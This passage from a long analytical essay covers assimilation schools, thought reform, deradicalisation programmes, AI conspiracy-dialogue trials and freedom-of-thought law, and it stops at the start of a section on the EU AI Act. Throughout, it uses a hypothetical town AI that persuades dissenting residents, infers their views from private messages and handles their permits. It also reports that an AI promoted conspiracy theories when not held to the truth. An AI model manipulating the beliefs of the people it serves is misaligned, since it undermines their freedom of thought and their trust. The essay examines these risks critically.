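The Canadian schools did enormous damage to indigenous languages but failed in their stated purpose of dissolving indigenous peoples, who still exist. Former pupils sued the government and the churches, and the settlement created the commission. French village schools at least offered pupils something in return for the local language, while the Canadian schools often kept children at manual work for half the day, taught them badly, and sent them back to a society that still treated them as Indians.

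### One common language for 125 million people

Under China's constitution, every ethnic group is free to use and develop its own language, but the state must also promote Mandarin throughout the country. Policy has shifted towards Mandarin. In 2020, schools in Inner Mongolia began switching three subjects from Mongolian to Mandarin, and many parents kept their children at home in protest.

On 12 March 2026, China's national legislature passed the Ethnic Unity and Progress Promotion Law, which took effect on 1 July. It requires schools, businesses, government bodies and social organisations to promote a "strong sense of community for the Chinese nation", according to JURIST's *China passes 'ethnic unity' law critics say threatens minority rights*. Dang (2026), in *China*, adds that the law formalises the promotion of Mandarin as the "national common language", and that critics expect officials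 to use it to treat demands for cultural autonomy as separatism. The vote was 2,756 to three, with three abstentions. China's minorities number more than 125 million people, or 8.89% of the population, according to census figures in Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026). The near-unanimous vote is almost no evidence of how many of them wanted the law.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, presents the country's ethnic unity law as a means to cohesion and shared prosperity. Zhang, in *How to perceive the Ethnic Unity and Progress Promotion Law of China?*, praises its clear rules and firm language. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) calls it a decisive turn from ethnic autonomy to enforced assimilation. Supporters have a case for teaching everyone Mandarin, since a Tibetan who speaks it can work anywhere in China, just as a Breton who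 spoke French could work anywhere in France. But that doesn't explain why Mongolian pupils should stop learning history in Mongolian, when they could learn Mandarin as an additional language.

United Nations bodies had raised similar concerns before the law passed. In February 2023, three independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council said that boarding schools housed about a million Tibetan children, taught them mostly in Mandarin, and appeared to be a mandatory programme for assimilating them. A month later, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights called on China to abolish coerced boarding for Tibetans. The Chinese government replied that families in thinly populated highlands choose these schools because the nearest day school is too far away. Outsiders can't easily check how free that choice is. If the state has closed the village school, parents may have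 had no other way to get their child an education. China's detention and re-education of Uyghurs in Xinjiang is much more coercive.

### Textbooks and radio

A state can also leave pupils in their homes and usual schools and change only what they read. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines a Chinese reform of this type. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high-school textbooks, and government documents set out the attitudes it wanted them to produce. Provinces adopted the books in different years, so two students from the same province who started a year apart might have read different textbooks, while two from a neighbouring province who started in those same years read the same ones. Comparing how much attitudes differed within each pair separates the effect of the books from differences between provinces and between years.

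VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* describes a survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had entered high school between 2006 and 2010. Students who had used the new textbooks were more likely to see China's political system as democratic and to trust government officials, and they were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed.

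The students studied were elite and had done well in exams on the material, so other pupils may have absorbed less of it. The study also compares one official curriculum with another, so it can't show how students would have thought without any political education. Even so, within three years of ordinary schooling, the reform achieved much of what its designers had planned.

Broadcasting can have a similar effect on adults. After the 1994 genocide, Rwanda's government used radio to promote a shared Rwandan identity in place of Hutu and Tutsi. Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand's *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019) compares people in villages that received the signal with people in villages where hills blocked it. In experiments, people who had been within reach of the broadcasts thought less in ethnic terms, trusted members of the other group more, and were more willing to meet them face to face. Most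 people would welcome that result in a country where neighbours had murdered each other. But the same government restricts public talk about ethnicity, which makes it hard for a group with a grievance to identify itself.

### The ban that made German names popular

After the First World War, some American states banned German in elementary schools to speed up assimilation. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) compared people of German descent who were at school when a ban began with older people, and with people of the same ages in states without a ban. Those affected by a ban were less likely to volunteer for the American forces in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German Americans and give their children distinctly German names.

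In Fouka's explanation, children learn a culture at school and at home, and parents who care about it do more at home when the school does less. Suppose a school gives a child two hours of German a week. A ban removes them, but angry parents might add three, perhaps by reading German stories aloud and sending the child to a German Sunday school. The child then gets more German than before, and spends those hours with people who resent the ban. Parents who care less add nothing, so a ban can make some families more German and others less. Fouka (2023) also argues that families influence each other, which can turn the reaction of a few into a backlash.

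Other researchers found that English-only school laws had almost no effect. According to a summary by SIOE, an association of economists who study institutions, immigrant children in states with these laws were no more likely to speak English fluently, read and write, stay in school or serve in the army. English literacy did improve among children in city centres and those whose parents were illiterate or spoke little English. The general explanation is that immigrants' children were becoming American quickly anyway. These findings are reasonably consistent with the earlier ones, because a law could do little for children's English and still offend people.

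The comparison with France suggests that backlash depends on more than how harsh a policy is. The American bans burdened families much less than the cow did. But French schools offered poor families a language they needed, while German-American children were already learning English, so the bans took something from them without giving them anything new.

German survived at home because the school's influence didn't extend there. Norway and Canada got around this by removing children from their homes, which a state wouldn't need to do if an AI could talk to every resident at home.

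### What the grandchildren say

Some descendants of assimilated minorities gained a great deal. *State intervention, education supply and economic growth in nineteenth-century France* (Montalbo, 2021) used the same 500-inhabitant cutoff as Blanc and Kubo and found that the schools helped municipalities grow. Blanc and Kubo found that places above the cutoff later produced more members of the French Resistance and fewer Nazi collaborators. Le Bihan notes that Brittany has had outstanding school results since the 1950s, and suggests that many Bretons used modern France to their own advantage. French also allowed a Breton writer or trade unionist to reach millions of people.

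Other descendants mostly describe loss. *Sannhet og forsoning* (2024), a paper by Sametinget, Norway's elected Sámi Parliament, discusses loss, violence, discrimination and trauma as serious human costs of Norwegianisation. Truth commissions hear mainly from people with something to report, so their interviews can't show what share of descendants feel this way.

Région Bretagne's *Enquête sociolinguistique 2024 sur les langues de Bretagne* (2025) surveyed 8,336 residents of historical Brittany by telephone. Some 31% had a grandparent who spoke Breton and 21% had a parent who did, but only 2.7% spoke it well themselves. So at most about one in eight of those with a Breton-speaking parent spoke it well. Among people who don't speak it, 33% would like to and 65% would not.

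A defender of assimilation can reasonably cite the 65%. A nurse in Rennes who would rather learn Spanish knows what she wants, and it would be odd to call her a victim. She has no duty to keep a language alive for her great-grandparents' sake. She may simply have other priorities, though some would call her indifference an adaptive preference.

However, she answered after the change. A farmer who spoke only Breton in 1880 could have objected to the whole project in defense of a way of life he knew from the inside. Hardly anyone could make that objection now, because those who would have made it are dead and their descendants grew up in French. The survey resembles the AI's score for final preferences, which also rises when the people who would have lowered it are gone. The nurse's contentment is good evidence that she lives well in French, but not that the teachers were entitled to humiliate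 her great-grandfather.

Many of those who don't want to learn Breton also seem to regret its decline. Among all respondents, 72% wanted schools to teach more of it.

### "Against their will"

Two international texts try to distinguish assimilation that people choose from assimilation that a state imposes. The first is the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, a Council of Europe treaty in force since 1998. Article 5 requires states to refrain from policies "aimed at assimilation" of members of national minorities "against their will", and to protect them from anyone else who tries to assimilate them. States may still pursue a general integration policy, such as teaching everyone the national language. According to the treaty's official commentary, the article doesn't prohibit voluntary assimilation.

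A policy therefore breaks the rule only if it has a forbidden aim and people don't want it. Both conditions are hard to apply to a school. A ministry can say it aims only to teach good French. A seven-year-old has no settled preference about which language to live in, and his parents may want him to speak French partly because a teacher made them ashamed of Breton when they were seven. The article doesn't address cases where an earlier policy produced the consent to a later one.

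The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, goes further in some respects. Article 8 gives indigenous peoples and individuals a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture. States must prevent and provide redress for any action with the "aim or effect" of depriving them of their integrity as distinct peoples, their cultural values or their ethnic identities, so good intentions alone don't excuse a government. The article also covers forced integration, which the European treaty leaves more room for. But the Declaration isn't a binding treaty, and it doesn't define "forced".

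Neither the Framework Convention nor the Declaration would have done much for most of the minorities discussed here. Of the four states with national assimilation policies, only Norway has joined the Framework Convention. France, which maintains that its citizens form a single people, has never signed it. China voted for the Declaration but says it has no indigenous peoples. Canada voted against the Declaration but later accepted it, and passed a law to implement it in 2021. Norway's Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development now reports on the Sámi under the Framework Convention at the Sámi Parliament's request, and the Sámi keep their separate status as an indigenous people.

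Neither article would protect the town's 30 dissenters in a dispute about closing time, because people who want bars to stay open late are not a national minority. They might qualify if policy A replaced their language or religion. Their lawyers would then have to argue that the AI assimilated them against their will, even though it persuaded them and never threatened them. The 25 converts would be unlikely to support that argument, because they now agree with the policy.

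### Slow to show, hard to undo

Assimilation can be almost complete decades before speaker counts show it. The number of Breton speakers in Brittany halved in six years, from about 214,000 in 2018 to 107,000 in 2024. This happened because parents had stopped speaking Breton to their children some 70 years earlier and the last large generation of speakers is now dying, not because of any recent policy. An official who counted speakers in 1960 would have found many and might have concluded that the language was safe.

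Assimilation also lasts longer than AI persuasion has so far. In Hackenburg's experiments, most of the change in adults' opinions disappeared within months, presumably because people returned to their earlier views. A child who has never spoken Breton can't return to it. If the town's AI ran the school as well as the permit office, a waiting period before the next vote would do little to reveal its influence on the pupils.

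Norway is now trying to undo some of the damage. Josefsen, Skogerbø and Hansen report in *Media coverage of the Parliament's consideration* that Parliament apologised for forced assimilation on 12 November 2024 and adopted 17 measures. The measures include language courses, training for public servants, and a centre to document the injustices of the policy. From 2027, the government must report on progress in every parliamentary term, according to International IDEA's *Parliament apologises for past forced assimilation policy* (2024). In Arctic Circle's *Reclaiming Truth*, the president of the Sámi Parliament welcomes the apology but writes that apologies alone can't repair the broken trust.

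Schools did much of the damage to France's regional languages, but the languages now depend on schools to survive because families have almost stopped passing them on. The Sénat's *Enseignement des langues régionales* (2025), a report by the upper house of parliament, warns that without strong action the languages will be nearly extinct in one or two generations. More than 107,000 primary pupils were taking lessons in a regional language in 2023, up 47% in two years, although the ministry's figure counts pupils taught for a few hours a year the same as those in full immersion. In 2021 the Constitutional Council struck down two articles of a new law promoting these languages, including the one on immersive teaching. Schools now rely on a government circular that allows such teaching in a modified form.

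The schools are producing some new speakers. In Région Bretagne's survey, 5.3% of parents had a child who spoke Breton, about twice the share of adults who spoke it, and 78% of those children had learned it mainly through teaching. But a language survives on its own only if people use it at home, and 70% of parents who still speak Breton always speak French to their children.

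## What do deradicalisation and re-education programmes show about correcting beliefs?

Schools assimilated minorities mostly through children, who had few settled views to give up. Other programmes have tried to change the firm beliefs of adults, often in prison. These are closer to what the town's AI would do to its 30 dissenters, and researchers have questioned some of the people who went through them. It is hard to tell whether these people changed their beliefs or only the answers they gave. Deradicalisation means a change of extremist belief, while disengagement means only a change of behaviour. A man who leaves a militant group because his wife insists on it has disengaged, even if he still thinks the group is right.

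### Father Luca's confession

In the early 1950s, China's new Communist government set out to replace people's "reactionary" ideas with its own, a process it called thought reform. The government applied it to students, teachers and other educated Chinese, and to foreigners it had imprisoned as spies. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners soon after China expelled them. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he divides their experience into 12 steps.

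Interrogators began by telling the prisoner that he was not who he thought he was. They told one French doctor, for example, that his profession was only a cover for spying. If he protested, the treatment got worse. His cellmates, who were also trying to reform themselves, surrounded him and shouted accusations. Before long he felt guilty without knowing what he had done. He also had to denounce his friends, which made him feel that he had betrayed the people who might have supported him. Then the officials became kinder, and he learned that confessing and studying earned him more kindness. Long study sessions taught him to judge his past by Communist standards. In the end his captors let him be a doctor again, but one who sympathised with Communism.

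The officials seldom had to invent events, because they could reinterpret real ones. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reports that they counted going to a party at a Western embassy as making contact with spies. If a prisoner rolled into his neighbour's space while asleep, they treated it as evidence that he was selfish.

A Catholic missionary whom Lifton calls Father Luca signed a confession that contained only real events, interpreted in the most damning way. Officials recorded him reading it aloud, and he helped them get a confession from a Chinese priest. When his ship reached Hong Kong a week after his release, he told reporters that his arrest had been a "misunderstanding". Within days he was calling the accusations false and writing articles against the Communist view of religion. But he kept some of what he had learned in prison. He admired the government's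 economic planning, and he thought his own Church had made mistakes in China.

Fifteen of the 25 were openly confused on their release, as Luca was. Three or four years later, Lifton judged that only one was still a true convert, a Jesuit with a history of intense conversions. Most of the others had become harsher critics of Communism than before their arrest. Many still felt fear and guilt, but they also tended to say the ordeal had made them stronger and more sensitive to other people.

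These prisoners went home to families and churches that rejected what they had learned, so their cases don't show that such conversions never last. Schein describes influence as unfreezing a person's beliefs, changing them and then refreezing them. Refreezing depends on having people around who share the new beliefs. The town's converts would have such people around them, because 70 of their neighbours already want policy A.

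### Why people mistook compliance for conversion

The American journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, and events in the Korean War seemed to show that it was real. As *On ‘modified human agents’* recounts, Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed in 1952 to waging germ warfare. After the armistice, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner chose to live in China. Newspapers reported that the Chinese had a scientific method of controlling minds.

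Those 21 were about one in 200 of the Americans who could have gone home; 4,418 did, according to the history website Korean War Educator. Most of the 21 later left China. Schein interviewed returning prisoners as an army psychologist and found that many had collaborated, but that most of them had not changed their politics. The Chinese had broken up the prisoners' friendships and chains of command, so each man faced the pressure alone. The social psychologist Albert Biderman said of the prisoners, "No one complied completely; no one resisted completely" (WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*). Findings like these had little effect on the popular idea of brainwashing, according to *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, a history of the idea in 1960s cinema.

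The public heard the prisoners' confessions but couldn't observe their beliefs. Schein and colleagues point out that two prisoners could sign identical confessions, one to get out of prison and the other because he had come to feel guilty. They interviewed 15 American civilians, chosen because they had either changed or successfully resisted, so the results can't show how common each outcome was. Some prisoners came out repeating Communist slogans and dropped them within a year. A few changed more deeply and worried for years about their own selfishness and the plight of the poor, but even they had not transferred their loyalty to the Communists.

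Compliance could still lead to belief. One man falsely confessed because he thought it would get him released. It didn't, and he despised himself for lying, which made it harder to resist the next demand. Schein and colleagues suggest that some prisoners found it easier to believe they were guilty than to accept that they had been weak. Proast's claim that force can change beliefs indirectly therefore had some truth to it.

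Clumsy persecution tended not to change prisoners' beliefs. One medical missionary decided that the Communists were hopeless after soldiers mistook his staplers for telegraph keys and accused him of espionage, and nothing that happened to him in prison changed his mind. The prisons that influenced people most were well run, with judges who spoke of leniency and apparently meant it. Prisoners who knew little Chinese were also harder to influence, and some "forgot" the language to protect themselves. The town's dissenters would lack these protections, because their AI would be competent, polite and fluent in any language they chose.

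### Rehabilitating the Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka until the army destroyed them in 2009. The government then sent about 12,000 people to rehabilitation centres. Hettiarachchi writes in *Sri Lanka rehabilitation programme* that the state regarded them as citizens whom their leaders had "misled". The centres offered schooling, job training, religious activities and yoga.

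*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) compared detainees who received the full programme with those who received a minimal version. The detainees answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and 11 about feelings of shame and insignificance, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. Over a year, extremism fell further among those who had the full programme. In a second study, former detainees expressed less extremism than comparable people in the community.

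The researchers explain this by people's need to feel that they matter. The Tigers had met that need for their members, and a trade or a qualification could meet it instead. If so, the programme reduced support for violence mostly without refuting anything, and a former fighter could still want a Tamil state.

Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program* criticises both the programme and the research on it. Officials in the post-war internment camps told people to give themselves up if they had spent "even a day" with the Tigers. The government thought that only 1,351 of the detainees, about one in nine, had been leaders or heavily involved. In a 2012 survey of 12 detainees, none knew of any choice about being there. United Nations investigators named eight centres where staff had tortured or otherwise abused people. Centre staff were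 present while the researchers collected answers, and two of the researchers had links to the programme. Ilankai Tamil Sangam is a Tamil association and hardly neutral, but these are serious objections to research based on a questionnaire about loyalty.

The second study's results are particularly doubtful because many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced visits at home. This gave them a stronger reason than their neighbours to deny supporting violence, whatever they thought. The first study is more reliable in this respect because both groups were in custody. But nobody had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

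Even a real effect might not carry over to other countries, because people released there may have an armed movement to rejoin, as members of Islamic State in Syria and Iraq did. XCEPT (2022), a review of prison programmes for the British government, notes that the Tigers had lost so completely that their released members had none.

### Clerics, volunteers and a boy who nodded

Saudi Arabia began a counselling programme for imprisoned militants in 2004. Clerics argue with them about what Islam permits, and the state helps those it releases find work and sometimes a wife. Prisoners can decline to take part, but they are then much less likely to be released. Officials at first claimed that almost nobody returned to militancy. In 2010 they acknowledged that about 25 of some 120 Saudis who had come home from the American prison at Guantánamo Bay had returned to militancy after going through the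 programme. One graduate, Said al-Shihri, became deputy leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

A former police detective and a former neo-Nazi founded EXIT-Deutschland in 2000. It works only with people who ask for help leaving extremist groups, mostly on the far right. A similar Swedish organisation, Exit, started in 1998. Clients of both can stop whenever they like. EXIT-Deutschland helps its clients stay safe and build new lives, and expects them to face up to what they believed. It says that only about 3% go back.

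In Britain, teachers, doctors and other public employees refer people they are worried about to Prevent, a government programme meant to stop people from becoming terrorists. Prevent received about 6,900 referrals in the year to March 2024, and roughly 500 of the people referred went on to Channel, which offers mentoring and other support. Participants must consent, or a parent must consent for a child, but the police may still take an interest in someone who refuses. A panel of local officials decides when the risk has fallen far enough to close the case.

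One of those closed cases was that of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014 and who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. Ali told the court that he "just knew to nod my head and say yes". His case can't show how well Channel works for other people, but he had worked out what his mentor wanted to hear while he was a teenager and not in custody.

### What a 3% failure rate can show

Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, found no agreement on what counts as success in reforming a terrorist, or even on what reform is. Muibu and colleagues (2025), who reviewed programmes for people already involved in violent extremism, point out that writers still often use "deradicalization", "disengagement" and "reintegration" interchangeably, so one programme may report on beliefs and another on arrests.

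Most programmes count arrests or returns to militancy, because these are easier to observe than beliefs. But a low rate is weak evidence that a programme works unless we know how many participants would have returned anyway. In a 2020 study of 557 people with jihadist convictions in Belgium, Thomas Renard found that fewer than 5% had gone back to terrorism. EXIT-Deutschland's 3% is less impressive by comparison, especially since its clients had already decided to leave when they contacted it.

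Better studies would be hard to run. Suppose 5% of released prisoners return to terrorism without a programme, and a good programme halves this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 900 prisoners with the programme and another 900 without it. Few countries have that many, and few ministers would agree to withhold help from half of them at random. XCEPT adds that evaluators should follow people for at least five years but rarely do. Even a study that met these requirements would only show who had returned to terrorism, so researchers would still need to find out whose beliefs had changed.

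### Xinjiang

From 2017, China detained hundreds of thousands of people, and by many estimates a million or more, in the western region of Xinjiang. Most were Uyghurs or members of other Muslim minorities. China called the detention sites vocational education and training centres. The reasons for detention could include ordinary religious habits, such as wearing a veil or growing a long beard.

The UN human rights office published an assessment of human rights in Xinjiang, China, on 31 August 2022. It drew partly on interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in re-education facilities there. None described being free to leave. About two-thirds of the former detainees reported treatment that amounted to torture or other abuse. The office concluded that the detentions might be crimes against humanity.

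China replied that the assessment relied on lies by hostile forces. It said that the centres taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremism, that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019, and that Xinjiang had suffered no terrorist attack since 2016. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment. In August 2024, the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place.

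The lack of attacks is poor evidence that anyone's beliefs changed, because the state was also watching the region closely and giving out long prison sentences. In 2019 journalists published instructions, which China called fabricated, for the centres' staff to score inmates on their "ideological transformation". If release depends on that score, an inmate who pretends well will behave like a sincere convert. After release, neither can safely tell a foreign researcher whether their conversion was sincere.

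### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

Experiments with AI avoid several of these problems. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known one in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something else with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and it was just as low two months later. About a quarter of the participants no longer believed the theory. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

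Later trials have mostly had similar results. Velez and colleagues cite a running review by Ben Tappin and others, in which the average effect across nine trials is 0.45 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people who haven't talked to the AI believe the theory more strongly than the average person who has.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the method on a more politically important belief. Before the 2024 American election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI checked the facts of each person's own claim, and in one version it also fitted the argument to their values. Both versions lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or simply telling people they were wrong. Fitting the argument to their values made no significant difference.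 Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, though it also had the most room to fall in that group.

The average effect is not much larger than the 0.36 standard deviations by which one open conversation moved Velez's participants on universal basic income, where neither side was simply wrong, so the truth of the corrections may not explain these results. In Costello's later experiments, an AI also promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them, unless it had to stick to the truth. The corrections may differ in how long they last. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot praise social media in a side experiment, 40% of its effect on opinion was gone in three weeks. People may retain a fact for longer once they have learned it, such as that a steel beam can weaken without melting.

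Velez and colleagues also say that chatbots have shifted deeply ingrained prejudices, sometimes durably. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with members of violent movements. A man who doubts the moon landings can change his mind and lose nothing, but a neo-Nazi who does so may lose all his friends and have to move house, and a chatbot can't do much about those losses.

### The people who argued back

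Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read the published transcripts of the 2024 experiment to see how people had resisted. Some thought the chatbot naive for trusting official sources. One told it, "I can't argue with a computer." Others were sure that liberals had programmed it. Resistance was central to the conversations of participants most invested in their theory, which is hard to reconcile with the large shifts Hopkins found among the strongest election deniers. The two groups may differ, since people can rate a belief highly without building their lives around it.

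Wardle and colleagues worry that the experience may have hardened some of these people's beliefs, or put them off AI in general. An average can hide such hardening. If 80 people lower their belief by 25 points and 20 raise theirs by five, the average still falls by 19. Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether corrections often backfire, but they want studies to follow up the people who left angry.

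Critics also object that nobody knows exactly what the treatment is. A one-paragraph instruction to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory produced 1.4 million words of argument. The model often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method built on open questions and sympathetic listening, without being told to. A different model or a slightly different instruction might have produced different behaviour. Nearly all such research has been done in English and in rich countries.

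Wardle and colleagues' ethical complaint is more relevant to the town. Participants told the chatbot about their health, politics and fears, and publishing the transcripts can expose them even if their names are removed. Wardle and colleagues want an independent board to consider which topics researchers should try to persuade people about. They also warn that experiments on "persuading" people out of beliefs that shape their worldview could easily be used against science. The complaint seems right, and it would apply more strongly to a government that kept the transcripts.

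### Who marks the test?

| Programme | Free to refuse or leave? | Aim disclosed? | What it tries to change | Who judges success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese thought reform | No | Yes | Politics and religion | The captors |
| Xinjiang centres | No, according to the UN office | Yes | Religious habits and loyalty to the state | The officials who decide on release |
| Sri Lankan rehabilitation | Apparently not | Yes | Support for violence, and loyalty to the Tigers | Officials, and researchers with links to them |
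| Saudi counselling | Yes, but at the cost of staying in prison | Yes | Religious arguments for violence | Clerics and security officials |
| Channel | Yes | Yes, when asking for consent | Anything officials think could lead to terrorism | A panel of officials |
| EXIT-Deutschland | Yes | Yes | Beliefs the client already doubts | The client and the organisation |
| AI dialogues | Yes | Partly, as people know it is an AI | Mostly false claims of fact | The participants' own ratings |

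Whether a programme discloses its aim hardly distinguishes good programmes from bad ones, although many proposals for governing AI persuasion rely on disclosure. The officials who chained Father Luca told him exactly what they wanted him to become. Knowing the aim is useful to someone who can leave, but a prisoner mainly learns from it what he should say.

The type of belief matters more. An election official can show a sceptic how the votes were counted, and the sceptic can check, but no record could show a Uyghur that she ought not to pray or a Tamil that he ought not to want his own state. "Correcting" beliefs like these means replacing them with ones the authorities prefer. Most of the town's disagreement about closing time is also of this kind.

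The AI trials also have the most believable measurements, because no participant's freedom or job depended on the answer. Someone who still believed in the conspiracy could say so and receive the same payment. This advantage has little to do with AI, and the town could get it too by having an outsider question its 25 converts in private, when none of them is waiting for a building permit.

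## What do freedom of thought and the bans on manipulative AI forbid?

Sri Lanka joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1980, almost 30 years before it sent about 12,000 people to rehabilitation centres. Article 18 of the treaty gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may never interfere with people's beliefs, even in a national emergency, though they may limit how people act on them, for example by rerouting a religious procession that would block a hospital entrance. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes the same distinction by permitting limits only on the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief.

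On paper, freedom of thought gives the town's 30 dissenters some of the strongest protection in human rights law. But courts have rarely applied it, and it isn't clear that an AI would violate it by persuading people to change their minds. Newer rules address manipulative AI directly, but they allow most persuasion.

### A right that courts seldom use

*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first comprehensive attempt within the United Nations to set out what the right covers. Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert whose reports don't bind governments. More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, yet he quotes a scholar who calls it "the only human right without any real application". The Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, has nearly always decided freedom of thought cases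 under other rights. In two of them, it found a breach of free expression and thought it unnecessary to consider freedom of thought as well.

Freedom of thought is hard to apply, partly because international law doesn't define "thought". Some scholars exclude emotions and preferences, while others would include a person's diary or search history. The right is also absolute, so if a court held that some kind of influence interfered with it, no public benefit could justify that influence. This gives judges a reason to interpret the right narrowly, or to rely on a different right that lets them weigh competing interests.

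Shaheed identifies four possible elements of the right to freedom of thought. People should not have to reveal their thoughts, and nobody should punish them for their thoughts or impermissibly alter them. The state may also have to provide conditions in which people can think freely, such as education and access to information. Some of the people he consulted distrusted the last element because a government could cite it to justify propaganda or re-education.

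The right not to reveal one's thoughts matters before the town's AI tries to persuade anyone, because the AI must first identify the 30 dissenters. Requiring residents to declare their views would clearly violate that right. It is less clear whether the AI may infer dissenters' views from their messages and permit applications in order to argue with them.

Impermissible alteration covers coercion, modification and manipulation. The Human Rights Committee counts restricting people's access to education, medical care or jobs as coercion, so a town that refused school places to families who still preferred policy B would probably violate the Covenant. But the Covenant's drafters said coercion did not include "moral or intellectual persuasion". Modification means changing the brain directly without consent, for instance with drugs or electrical stimulation. It would cover the AI that altered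 Dave to stop him enjoying cracking his knuckles, but not one that talked to him.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and Shaheed doesn't try to settle this. He suggests asking whether the person freely consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether the influencer is using greater power to promote one account and exclude others, and whether the influence does harm. Some of the experts he cites think manipulation requires harm. Others say harm only makes manipulation worse, and that influence which undermines someone's reasoning can violate freedom of thought even when the result is good.

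### The cantor's wife and the airmen

The European Court of Human Rights has said more about persuasion than the UN has, mostly because of a law passed by Greece's dictatorship in the late 1930s. The law made it a crime to try to "intrude on the religious beliefs" of someone of another faith by inducements, by fraud, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, broke it by visiting the wife of an Orthodox cantor to discuss the Bible.

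In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism violated Article 9. It reasoned that religious freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change religion would have no practical effect. The court distinguished bearing witness from improper proselytism, which can include offering material or social advantages, putting pressure on people in distress, or even violence and brainwashing. It didn't define improper proselytism further, because the Greek courts had only repeated the law's wording without explaining what Kokkinakis had done wrong.

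Two dissenters at the European Court of Human Rights thought that teaching a religion "entails openness and uprightness", and that Kokkinakis had got into the house on a pretext. Judge Pettiti agreed with the majority's result but thought the law itself violated Article 9. He warned that letting a state decide who is too weak-minded to hear an argument gives it a dangerous power, and he would have limited persuasion only when it involved coercion or manipulative techniques.

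In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the convictions of three Pentecostal officers in the Greek air force who had tried to convert airmen of lower rank. One airman, Kokkalis, testified that one officer had started religious discussions with him about 30 times and another about 50 times. The officers were always polite, and there was no evidence of threats or rewards. The Court based its decision on the officers' power over the airmen, because an airman may find it hard to walk away from a conversation that his superior has started. It thought the officers could have put pressure on the airmen without meaning to.

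Two of the officers had also tried to convert a civilian, Anastassia Zounara, whose marriage was breaking down. According to her, they said that the devil possessed her and her children. The Court held that convicting the officers for this violated Article 9, although it sounds much worse than anything Kokkalis heard. Zounara had gone to the officers herself and was eventually able to cut them off.

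The hardest case involved Nikolaos Kafkas, an airman who did convert. He told the appeal court that nobody had pressed him and that he had started the discussions himself. By seven votes to two, the European Court accepted the Greek courts' finding that the officers had taken advantage of their rank, and said that he "must have felt to a certain extent constrained". The judges therefore considered his situation and didn't treat his approval as decisive, even though this meant contradicting an adult's account of his own mind.

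A resident who needs a permit from the same AI that tries to discuss closing time is in much the same position as Kokkalis, while one who opens the chatbot at home out of curiosity is more like Zounara. The comparison isn't exact, because both Greek cases were about how far the state could go in punishing private believers. The Court didn't address in either judgment what the state itself may do to change people's minds.

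In 1976, in a case about sex education in Danish schools, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may teach subjects that touch on values if it does so in an objective, critical and pluralistic way. The state must not aim to indoctrinate children against their parents' religious or philosophical convictions. An AI instructed to convert pupils to a contested moral view would probably fail this test. But the Court based the rule on parents' rights over their children's education, so it doesn't obviously protect adults.

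### The AI Act, condition by condition

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Two days later, the Commission explained them in guidelines that are not binding (Pingen 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, applies only if someone supplies or uses an AI system and all its other conditions are met. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

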